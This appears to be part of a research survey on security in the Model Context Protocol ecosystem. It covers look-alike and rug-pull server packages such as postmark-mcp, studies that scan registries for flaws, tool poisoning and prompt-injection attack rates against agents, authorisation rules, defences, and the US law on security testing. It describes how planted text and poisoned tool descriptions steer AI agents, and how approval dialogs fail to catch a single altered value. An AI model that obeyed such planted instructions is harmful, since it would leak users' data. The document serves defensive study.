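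In this attack, the agent called the right tool with the right recipient, and the server then added the extra address in code that no approval dialog displays. The attack needed no prompt injection, and the best model of 2026 would not have stopped it. The package was both a look-alike and a rug pull. Its clean early versions would have reassured anyone who inspected the code before installing it.

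*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examines how such servers get into registries, using 67,057 entries collected from six of them. Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are essentially indexes that link to code stored elsewhere, often on GitHub, while Smithery and npm host the files themselves.

An attacker can publish a server under a name similar to an existing server's, such as "github-mcp" instead of "github", or take over a listing that users already trust. Some server owners left access tokens in the configuration examples on mcp.so, and anyone who finds such a token may be able to alter the owner's code. If a developer renames or deletes a GitHub account, someone else may be able to claim the old name, and the registry's links will then lead to the new owner's code.

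Li and Gao blame weak vetting and the lack of continuing ownership checks. The official registry checks the publisher's account or domain, which stops someone from publishing under Postmark's domain but not under a similar name. The other marketplaces seem no stricter, since nine of the eleven that OX Security tried accepted its test entry.

Many listings are also unmaintained. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. Flaws in an abandoned server may never be fixed, and its owner is unlikely to notice a takeover.

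### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often entries change in the complete official registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the text or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same.

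These percentages sound worse than they are. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had changes to their description, a short blurb for people who browse the registry. The registry limits this blurb to 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*), and it is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. Most such edits are probably harmless.

More worryingly, 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. From outside, a rug pull would look the same as a change of hosting company. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves was malicious and expects that most were routine. But the registry has no way to distinguish the two, and installed clients get no notice of the move.

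The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so a server can replace all its tools without leaving a trace in the version history. Both studies of change therefore miss the text that matters most for tool poisoning. The postmark-mcp attack would have appeared in such data only as a new version number.

Bharti, who runs a scanner for registry descriptions, followed the official registry for 89 days, until late July 2026, and reported much less change than Kraishan. Three quarters of the servers never changed, 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description in that time. The results differ mostly because the two studies divide by different totals. Kraishan's 51.1% covers only servers that had published more than one version, which are naturally the ones that change. As a share of the whole registry, it is 21%, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's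 study. The studies also covered different periods and compared different fields.

Kraishan's census goes too far in inferring that a typical user's review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. The inference rests on the median time to the first change, which was zero days among servers that changed at all. But that interval appears to start when the publisher first lists the server, so correcting a typing error an hour after publication would also count as zero days. Bharti also found that new servers change most, which fits the simpler explanation that publishers make corrections soon after listing.

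### How many published servers have flaws?

Several teams have scanned published code for flaws. In an early study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) combined a general code-analysis tool with a scanner made for MCP. The five studies below cover overlapping sets of servers, but their main figures measure different things.

| Study | Examined | Method | Result |
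|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | General code analysis and an MCP scanner | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities; 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries in six registries | Their own scanner, on servers from the four index-type registries | 833 vulnerable servers; 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 repositories | Three rounds of AI review, then manual review | 93 of 2,287 sampled findings exploitable (4.1%) |
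| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | 31 text patterns, checked against 414 manual labels | 11.1% with a high-severity finding; about 7.6% after correction |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | AI-assisted code analysis, with manual tests for a sample of 100 servers | 124 of 150 sampled reports reproduced |

Much of the difference comes from whether missing authentication counts as a flaw. Kraishan found signs of unauthenticated network exposure in 9.6% of servers, which is most of the 11.1%. Typically, the server listened on all network interfaces, accepted requests from any website, or had authentication explicitly switched off. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication, because most MCP servers are known to lack it. Excluding it would lower Kraishan's corrected rate for high-severity flaws from 7.6% to about 0.7%. However, Kraishan's census has no separate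 class for SQL injection or path traversal, which together made up 45% of the flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed.

Whether a tool's behavior counts as a flaw depends partly on what access the attacker is assumed to have. Zha and colleagues assume an outsider who can already call a server's tools, and they reproduced 105 single-tool flaws in a sample of 100 servers, although some servers may have had several. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed findings in which calling the server already implied dangerous access, so a tool that runs commands for its caller would be a vulnerability under the first approach but a product feature under theirs. The previous section's attacks suggest that the assumption Zha and colleagues make is often right for agents, because attackers can use planted text to control what an agent asks a local server to do.

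**How reliable the detector is.** Kraishan corrected each class of flaw by the share of findings that held up under manual review:

corrected rate = (k / n) × ρ

Here k is the number of servers the scanner flagged, n is the number it scanned, and ρ is the share of checked findings that were real. For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers, or 1.06%. Only 7 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real, so the corrected rate is 0.18%, a sixth of the raw rate. ρ is uncertain because one person did all the labelling, but most studies make no correction.

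Zha and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 100 servers, which removes any difference in the code:

| Scanner | Findings reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |
| A language model without special tools | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| The team's own SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 (83%) |

The raw counts from these five tools give very different pictures of the ecosystem. SCAN-MCP did best, but its designers also ran the comparison, and it missed 43 real single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports across the full 10,121 servers have therefore not all been confirmed and do not include every flaw, and Zha and colleagues warn against using them to measure how common vulnerabilities are.

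Trend Micro's 4.1% is a share of AI-generated findings, not of servers. Oliveira and Fiser multiply it by the number of repositories to estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of them are exploitable, which doesn't follow. The sample came from slightly more than 15,000 findings, and 4.1% of those is about 610 flaws, in a smaller number of repositories because some have more than one. The true number could be higher, since the researchers did not check the 1,849 sampled findings that the last AI reviewer had discarded. Li and Gao's 833 servers also can't be used to calculate a rate for all 67,057 entries, because their scanner did not cover npm or Smithery.

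Estimates of tool poisoning vary widely. Hasan and colleagues report it in 5.5% of servers, while Kraishan found none in 14,353 using pattern matching, which would miss a disguised instruction. Some of the 5.5% may be false alarms, since Shaikh and Montaruli found that harmless descriptions can also trigger a scanner. Li and Gao's count of 18 suspicious or vulnerable descriptions also suggests that the number is low. Openly worded poisoning of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated seems very rare in public registries, and missing authentication is far more common.

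All five results describe published code, and much of it may have few users. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, and half had none. Scans of running servers are needed to learn which flaws outsiders can reach.

### Can users tell which servers are risky?

A server's star count is a poor guide to its security. Across the census, stars had practically no correlation with the number of findings. If two servers have the same age and amount of code, the one with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of a high-severity finding. But popular servers tend to be larger, and scanners find more in larger servers, so the advantage mostly disappears when a user compares real listings. Recent updates and a declared licence were also poor guides.

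Silent changes were a somewhat better warning sign. Servers with at least one had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless maintenance, which is more plausible than one causing the other.

Oliveira and Fiser also looked for signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and excessive error handling. They found these signs in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with an estimate of at least 20% of all repositories. However, GitHub recorded activity by AI coding bots in only 3% of the flawed repositories, compared with 8.3% of all repositories. The first comparison is not good evidence that AI-written servers are less secure, since it may partly reflect size. A larger codebase is more likely to contain both emoji and bugs.

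## How far do the protocol's rules and current defences reduce the risk?

MCP's rules mostly protect the connection between programs. They make it harder to steal a user's login or use it with the wrong server. But a server that follows every login rule can still send a poisoned description, and the protocol can't control what the model does after reading it. Other defences have to address that risk, and each works against only some attacks.

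### Binding rules and recommendations

The specification marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". These are the main security rules in the Model Context Protocol page on tools and in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

| Party | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs; if it uses authorisation, accept only tokens issued for that server | Tell the client which permissions an operation needs |
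| Client | Distrust a server's hints about its tools unless the server is trusted; if it uses authorisation, name the server each token is for | Ask the user before sensitive operations, show the inputs, check results before the model reads them, keep a log |

According to the protocol's overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the word formal force only in capitals, so the sentence doesn't override the weaker recommendation on tool calls.

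The table shows that MCP has some binding security requirements, although Mohiuddin claims in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF that it has none. These requirements have large gaps. Authorisation is optional, and its rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. Some requirements are also impossible to verify. For example, servers must sanitise their outputs, but no known procedure removes every prompt injection from a text while keeping the text useful.

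Developers also ignore clear rules. Since June 2025, the protocol has required clients to name the server a token is for, and servers to check that the token is meant for them. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that many implementations still omit both steps, though it gives no figure.

### How the authorisation rules became stricter

In OAuth, an authorisation server logs the user in and issues tokens that the MCP server accepts. The two servers may belong to different companies. The protocol's revision of 18 June 2025 introduced the rule that ties each token to one server, according to *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a guide by the security vendor Tigera. A server that receives such a token can't use it elsewhere, as long as the other servers check which server it was issued for.

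The Model Context Protocol guidance for the same revision also forbade token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service. The second service may rely on the token to limit or monitor requests, and passthrough can bypass those controls. Passthrough also makes it hard to tell from the logs which client sent a request. According to Descope, another login vendor, the June revision stopped clients from falling back on default login addresses. Servers must now publish their authorisation server's location.

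The November 2025 revision added incremental consent, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. An application can start with few permissions and ask for more when a task needs them.

The revision of 28 July 2026 went further. A client that connects to many servers may deal with many authorisation servers, and one of them may belong to an attacker. In a mix-up attack, this attacker gets the client to hand over a login code that an honest authorisation server issued. To prevent this, authorisation servers should now name themselves as the issuer in each response. The client records the issuer it expects before the login starts and then applies these rules:

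| Server announced that it names the issuer | Response names the issuer | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the record and rejects a mismatch |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the record and rejects a mismatch |
| No | No | Continues |

The last row leaves a gap, because the client has nothing to compare when an honest authorisation server doesn't send its issuer. Sending it is only recommended for now because, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the rule, some servers don't do so yet. The maintainers expect to make it mandatory later. The check also doesn't protect the client if it took the expected issuer from a source it had not validated.

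Relatedly, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to store the credentials they get when registering with an authorisation server under that issuer's name, and never to use them with another issuer. If an MCP server switches to a different authorisation server, the client has to register again. An attacker who takes over an MCP server and points it to a new authorisation server therefore can't collect the old credentials this way.

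The revision also limits when a server can ask the user for something. Earlier versions recommended that servers do this only while handling a request from the client. The protocol's maintainers made this a requirement so that a question never reaches the user "out of nowhere". This removes one opportunity for phishing, but a malicious server can still ask a deceptive question when the agent calls one of its tools.

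Finally, the revision removed sessions. Previously, a remote server could give each client a session identifier to send with every request. Someone who stole the identifier could impersonate the user if the server relied on it. Now each request stands alone and carries its own token, so there is no protocol-level session to hijack. A stolen token is still dangerous, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens.

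Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that earlier versions already included login based on OAuth 2.1, and that none of this revision's six authorisation refinements is a new concept. The refinements apply old lessons from web logins to agents that deal with many servers. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, therefore gives the revision too much credit for a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements.

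None of them checks whether a particular action is sensible. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by the access-control vendor Permit.io, argues that someone has to add a separate check for each tool call. The GitHub attack supports this, since the agent had a valid token and used it for actions the token allowed.

### What developers now have to build themselves

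Without sessions, the protocol doesn't keep track of a server's unfinished task while the server waits for the user's answer. The server can instead send the client a block of data that describes the task, and the client returns the block with the answer. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks whether to delete three files. If the server doesn't protect the block, a malicious client can change the list of files and mark the question as already answered. The server then deletes the wrong files without the user's agreement.

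Here the attacker controls the client, whereas most attacks on MCP users come from a server or from planted text. The danger is greatest for a server with many customers, because one customer's client might alter or guess data belonging to another customer's task.

The final specification requires servers to detect tampering when the block affects access or actions. A server can do this by attaching a code that only someone with its secret key can compute. According to Körbächer, developers still have to manage the keys, set an expiry time and decide whether a block may be used twice. A valid block for a one-time payment could trigger the payment again if it is reused. To prevent that, the server has to remember which blocks it has accepted, so it again has to store some of the state that the new design had made unnecessary.

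Descope sees the same pattern in the protocol's removal of an identifier for questions that users answer outside the application. Developers now have to preserve the security that came with the identifier.

Zavodchik and colleagues list further burdens:

- A client can attach unsigned information to any request. A server that trusts a client's claim to be an administrator would give it an administrator's rights.
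- The tool's name now appears in both the header and the body of a request. If the two differ, security equipment may check one while the server acts on the other.
- Servers can display interactive panels inside the AI application. The host isolates these panels, but a compromised one can still show a fake form and send the answers to an attacker.
- A client can start an expensive background task with one request and disconnect, leaving the server to do the work.

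The first problem is an old programming mistake that would be dangerous under any protocol, and the specification already requires servers to reject requests whose header and body don't match. The other two need more work, such as setting quotas for background tasks. Akamai sells protection for such systems and published its analysis before the final release, but its main point still holds. According to SecurityWeek's summary, servers built on the new version have a larger attack surface, although the protocol itself is not becoming more vulnerable.

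### Checks before a server runs

Registry review can keep out impostors and servers with known malicious code. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes Microsoft's plan for a Windows registry that would require signed code, declared privileges and security testing, and bar silent changes to tool definitions. A signature identifies the publisher and lets Microsoft revoke a bad server, but it can't show that the publisher is honest. Review in today's marketplaces seems much weaker, judging by OX Security's test entries.

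A user can also pin a server, which means keeping it at one version so that updates don't install automatically. This works well against a rug pull in a local package, and would have protected anyone who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp. But a user who pins a server also misses security fixes. A Langflow installation pinned to version 1.12.8, for example, would still have the critical flaws that IBM disclosed in October.

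Users can't pin a remote server's code, because its operator can replace it at any time. A host can at least save the tool descriptions and compare them later. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies such a comparison for a gateway between the agent and its servers, which must also block a call if one of its own checks fails. Each change gets a severity rating, which could reduce the number of pointless warnings, but the comparison can't detect a change to the code alone.

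Scanners look for suspicious instructions in tool descriptions. They can find openly worded attacks but may miss disguised ones, and they can't check what a tool will return later. They also raise false alarms. The simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tried flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. At that rate, reviewers for a registry with 10,000 harmless descriptions would have to check about 720 false alarms. They would probably find few real attacks among the flagged descriptions, because openly worded poisoning seems to be rare in public registries.

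### Limits while the agent works

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. It can stop a local weather server from reading the user's documents, even if the server is malicious. MCP doesn't supply a sandbox, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* leaves isolating a local server to the people who deploy it. That choice is part of the dispute over how local servers start.

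A sandbox can't stop a server from misusing access it needs for its job. The postmark-mcp package had to contact an email service, and it sent the extra copies of emails through the same service. It is unclear how much sandboxes lower attack rates in practice.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a successful attack. In the GitHub case, a token without write access would have stopped the agent from opening the pull request that leaked the data, and a token for the public repository alone would have stopped it from reading the private data. Few users seem to choose such limits. About 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server, according to a post on tool hints by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Permissions also tend to grow during a long task. When a client needs more access, the specification recommends that it request the new permissions together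 with all the earlier ones, so it doesn't lose any.

An extension listed on the Model Context Protocol blog lets an organisation manage its staff's access to servers centrally, without a separate login for each application. This reduces risk if administrators grant little access, but it removes the consent page where an employee might have noticed an excessive request.

Human approval works best for conspicuous actions, such as deleting a folder. Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, and hosts can use these hints to decide when to ask for approval. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive by default. But a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only, so a host should skip approval only when there is reason to trust the server. As of the maintainers' March 2026 post, no host showed the hints in its approval dialogs.

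User approval often fails to stop an attack that changes one value in a call the user wanted, especially if the dialog doesn't show the value in full. Frequent approval requests also make users careless. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes.

Limits on data flow address the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action. The agent avoids using both colours in the same task. Under this rule, an agent that had read a public GitHub issue could not have published anything afterwards without a new task or the user's approval. The rule works even if the planted text misleads the model, because the software around the model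 enforces it.

However, coding agents often need both colours. Reading a bug report and proposing a fix is normal work, but such a rule would treat it the same way as the GitHub attack. Someone also has to label every tool correctly, and labels from an untrusted server cannot be relied on. GitHub and OpenAI have co-authored a proposal for standard labels, which was still a draft in March 2026. I found no measured attack rate for this defence, so the case for it is theoretical.

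### How much does a resistant model help?

A model trained to ignore planted instructions protects against attacks in any text it reads, including text that no scanner has checked. The lowest attack success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests was 0.4%, for Claude Fable 5. That is roughly two successful attacks in about 500 runs, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. A resistant model also can't stop harmful code inside a server such as postmark-mcp.

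Even a low rate adds up if an attacker can try many times. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%. The same formula gives the following values for other rates:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
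|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 12.4% (GPT-5.5) | 73% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker has 100 different texts, of which one always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 texts is certain to succeed, while one who picks a text at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance. Attackers can learn from failures, which raises the success rate of later attempts. A host that blocks the sender after the first attempt keeps the number of attempts small.

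The attempts can target different people. One planted bug report may reach 100 agents. If those agents all run the same model, the attempts will probably succeed or fail together more often than the formula assumes.

Other defences can lower p. If a host's other checks stop nine out of ten injections that would otherwise succeed, a rate of 1% falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%. This again assumes independence, but a text that persuades the model may also lead it to give the user a plausible reason to approve the call.

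### Where current defences leave gaps

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 defence products and prototypes with 49 types of attack, and assigns each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest. One checkpoint isn't enough. For example, a registry can inspect only what the publisher submits, so if the server changes its behaviour later (a rug pull), the host has to catch it.

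The table converts the percentages in their summary into numbers of attacks:

| Where the first defence belongs | Attacks | Most covered by a single tool |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9 | 4 |
| Host | 13 | 5 |
| Client | 11 | 4 |
| Server | 6 | 3 |
| Network connection | 4 | 2 |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 6 |

The researchers conclude that defences are concentrated where tools are easiest to inspect, and that hosts and network connections have too little protection. "Covered" means only that a defence is in a position to detect, block or limit an attack. The researchers did not run the attacks, so a defence that covers one could still miss it most of the time. Users can also combine defences, which would cover more than the last column suggests.

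The percentages are unreliable because the study's text and tables are inconsistent. According to the text, only one tool offers any protection for the network connection, but the summary table lists three. The summary table also lists ToolHive, a system for deploying servers, as fully covering all six registry attacks, while the detailed table shows it covering none. The broad pattern is plausible, but the study is a poor guide for choosing a product.

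*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extended protocol to close several gaps at once. It would verify the identity of every agent and server, check each action against a policy and keep a complete record. The paper supports the design with examples and a list of the threats each part addresses, but it reports no measured attack rates. Verified identities would help investigators trace an attack, though they would not have stopped the one on GitHub. The policy check would face the same difficulty as the colour rule, because it would have to tell a harmful pull request from a useful one.

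## Whose permission does a test need under contracts and law?

Only a test can show whether a defence works on a running service. Because an MCP connection can run through systems with different owners, a test may need permission from each owner. A researcher who tests without permission may break a contract, gain unauthorised access to a computer, or both. These are separate legal questions, and the answers differ between countries. Most of the cases below come from the United States, where many of the companies involved are based.

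### The contracts behind one test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the remote server from the otter search mishandles an oddly worded query. The researcher has an agent send the query, which takes the same route as an ordinary search. At least five sets of rules may apply:

| Rules | Who has usually agreed to them | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's usage policy | The researcher, or the host maker if it pays for the model | Whether customers may look for flaws with the model, and in whose systems |
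| Host's terms | The researcher | Whether users may automate or modify the application |
| Registry's rules | The server's author, as publisher | Whether someone may list a server only as a test |
| Hosting company's policy | The server's author, as customer | Which tests a customer may run or allow on rented machines |
| Search engine's terms | The server's author, as account holder | How many queries the account may send, and of what kind |

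The researcher may have accepted only the first two agreements. The server's author made the other three, so a test can cause trouble for the author under a contract the researcher has never read. For example, if the test's odd queries look like abuse, the search company may suspend the author's account, and the server will stop working for everyone.

One company can also set several of these rules. GitHub hosts the code of many MCP servers, publishes a server of its own and runs the service behind it. Its bug bounty programme rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In the programme's legal terms, GitHub waives conflicting site policies "for the sole and limited purpose" of permitting research under the programme. Anthropic's policy for people who test its systems allows only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out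 industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who looks for flaws in both GitHub's server and Anthropic's Claude Desktop has to follow both companies' rules.

### Why one owner cannot consent for the rest

The otter server's developer can let a researcher send strange queries to the developer's own code, but can't give permission on behalf of the hosting company or the search company. The developer's contract with the search company allows the developer to search, but probably not to let strangers test the search engine.

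Companies that arrange security tests put this in writing. HackerOne runs a platform where organisations invite outside researchers to look for flaws. Its customer terms, introduced in May (HackerOne, 2026), require a customer who requests a test of third-party software, services or infrastructure to have "all necessary rights and authorizations" and to be able to pass that permission on to the researcher.

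This clause requires the customer to get permission but doesn't grant it. If the customer wrongly believes it has permission, the third party can still take action against the researcher. Under the same terms, the customer must cover HackerOne's costs if a third party sues over work the customer requested. That protection extends to HackerOne's employees and agents, but the terms define researchers as neither. A researcher who wants similar protection would need to get it through another agreement.

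GitHub also warns researchers in its terms that if they test another company's systems, "we cannot bind that third party", and that the company may sue or inform the police. GitHub advises them to check the company's bug bounty policy or contact the company before testing.

### When do terms of service bind a tester?

Terms of service are a contract, so the user has to agree to them in some form. Usually the user ticks a box or creates an account on a page that links to the terms. If the link is hard to notice, a court may find that the user never agreed. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's chatbot Grok did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the company's terms. The company therefore could not rely on a clause in them to move a privacy suit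 to Texas.

That dispute did not involve security testing, but the problem may be greater with MCP. A client can connect to a remote server without opening a web page, so neither the agent nor its user may ever see the terms. The server's owner could then have trouble proving that a contract exists. A researcher who has an account with the service, or who read the terms before testing, has a much weaker argument that there is no contract.

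A breach of contract typically leads to a closed account or a civil claim, not prosecution. Losing an account can be serious for someone whose work depends on a particular model. Whether a good reason can ever justify the breach is both a legal and an ethical question.

But the absence of a contract is not permission. Someone who has never agreed to a company's terms can't break them, but can still gain unauthorised access to its computers.

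### What counts as unauthorised access?

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One of its central provisions applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and the computer's owner can also sue if the violation caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

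The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database that his department allowed him to use only for police work. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to the information. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

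With MCP, an employee who is allowed to query a customer database through a tool, but does so for a forbidden private purpose, resembles Van Buren. An employee who uses a path traversal flaw to read files outside the permitted folder has instead bypassed a restriction on access.

In a footnote, the court left open whether only technical barriers, such as a login, count as a gate, or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. *Van Buren* is therefore good evidence that a bad motive alone doesn't make permitted access a crime, but it does not establish that breaking terms of service can never violate the CFAA.

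*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows that copying data from a website can break a contract even if it isn't unauthorized access. The data company hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn objected. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that this probably wasn't access "without authorization", because the pages were public. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

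An MCP server isn't open to all testing just because it lacks a login. LinkedIn meant the public to see those profiles, whereas many MCP servers lack a login because of a mistake or a careless default, as Langflow did. An open endpoint, meaning a network address that answers anyone, is therefore not proof that the owner agreed to the request. Even an owner who deliberately offers otter searches to the public hasn't invited people to try to make the server run commands. The CFAA also has separate offences for causing damage, so a test that crashes a server can be a problem even if anybody was free to connect.

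The following examples show how the two questions can have different answers under US law:

| Test | Contract | Hacking law |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher runs a copy of a server on a private laptop, with forwarding switched off | Only the software licence matters | The researcher owns the computer |
| An account holder automates queries although the terms forbid it | Probably a breach | The Supreme Court left open whether contractual limits count |
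| A person without an account calls an unprotected tool that returns private records | Possibly no contract to break | Unsettled, and riskier if the person knew the records were private |
| A person uses a leaked token to open someone else's files | A breach if the person has agreed to the terms | Close to the core of what the law forbids |

### The Justice Department's promise to researchers

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under its definition, such research has to meet three conditions:

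- The person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The person works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The person uses the findings primarily to make that class of devices or services, or their users, safer.

The policy also says that violating an access restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. The department's examples include embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. It focuses on people who have no authorisation at all, or who knowingly enter a part of a computer that is closed to them, such as other users' emails. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, whatever they call their work.

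For an MCP researcher, the second condition, that testing be designed to avoid harm, probably matters most. Sending one malformed query to a test account is easy to defend on those grounds, but copying a stranger's emails to show that the attack works is much harder to defend.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing CFAA charges. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil suits, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the government would not prosecute. State hacking laws also remain in force, and some are even broader than the CFAA, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). The department can also change its policy without a vote in Congress.

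The policy's coverage of AI research is less clear. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability". Command injection in an MCP server plainly qualifies, and prompt injection that leaks private files very likely does too. Testing a model for biased answers is a more doubtful case, because nobody's security is at stake.

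### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the most relevant recent case, an AI agent used a website against the site owner's wishes. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that a user can ask to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

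Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that its agent was not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity until the case is decided.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows:

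1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that gains access.
2. Access means entering a computer system. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.
3. On these facts the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.
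4. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, so courts should resolve real ambiguities in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading might also have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law. New facts showing that Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely could also lead to a different outcome. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

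The August ruling stands because the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is still going to trial, which the trial judge had already scheduled for 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026). The lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues nevertheless call the ruling an "early and influential guidepost" for retailers (*Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

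This reasoning is less favorable to researchers than to Perplexity. If the person who directs an agent is the one who gains access, then a researcher who sends an agent to test someone's server is the one accessing that server. The subtitle of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might," makes the same point.

The reasoning also fits some MCP servers better than others. A local server that contacts a service from the user's own computer looks much like Comet. A remote server contacts the service from its operator's computer, so step 2 would not protect the operator in the same way. The ruling does not address MCP, and a court might see other differences.

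The court also did not decide whether Amazon's objection made the access unauthorised, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is still relevant to that question. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media contacts. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to be sent through their Facebook accounts. The court held it liable under the CFAA because it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The August ruling distinguished this case but did not overturn it. Researchers therefore can't assume that using only their own account makes their access authorised once the service's owner has told them to stop.

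### Other open questions in US law

Even a small test can cost a service's owner a lot of money. Amazon's claimed losses included many hours employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet, and the trial judge accepted that the losses exceeded $5,000. The appeals court did not rule on this. A company that spends a week investigating a researcher's unexpected query might likewise try to claim that time as a loss.

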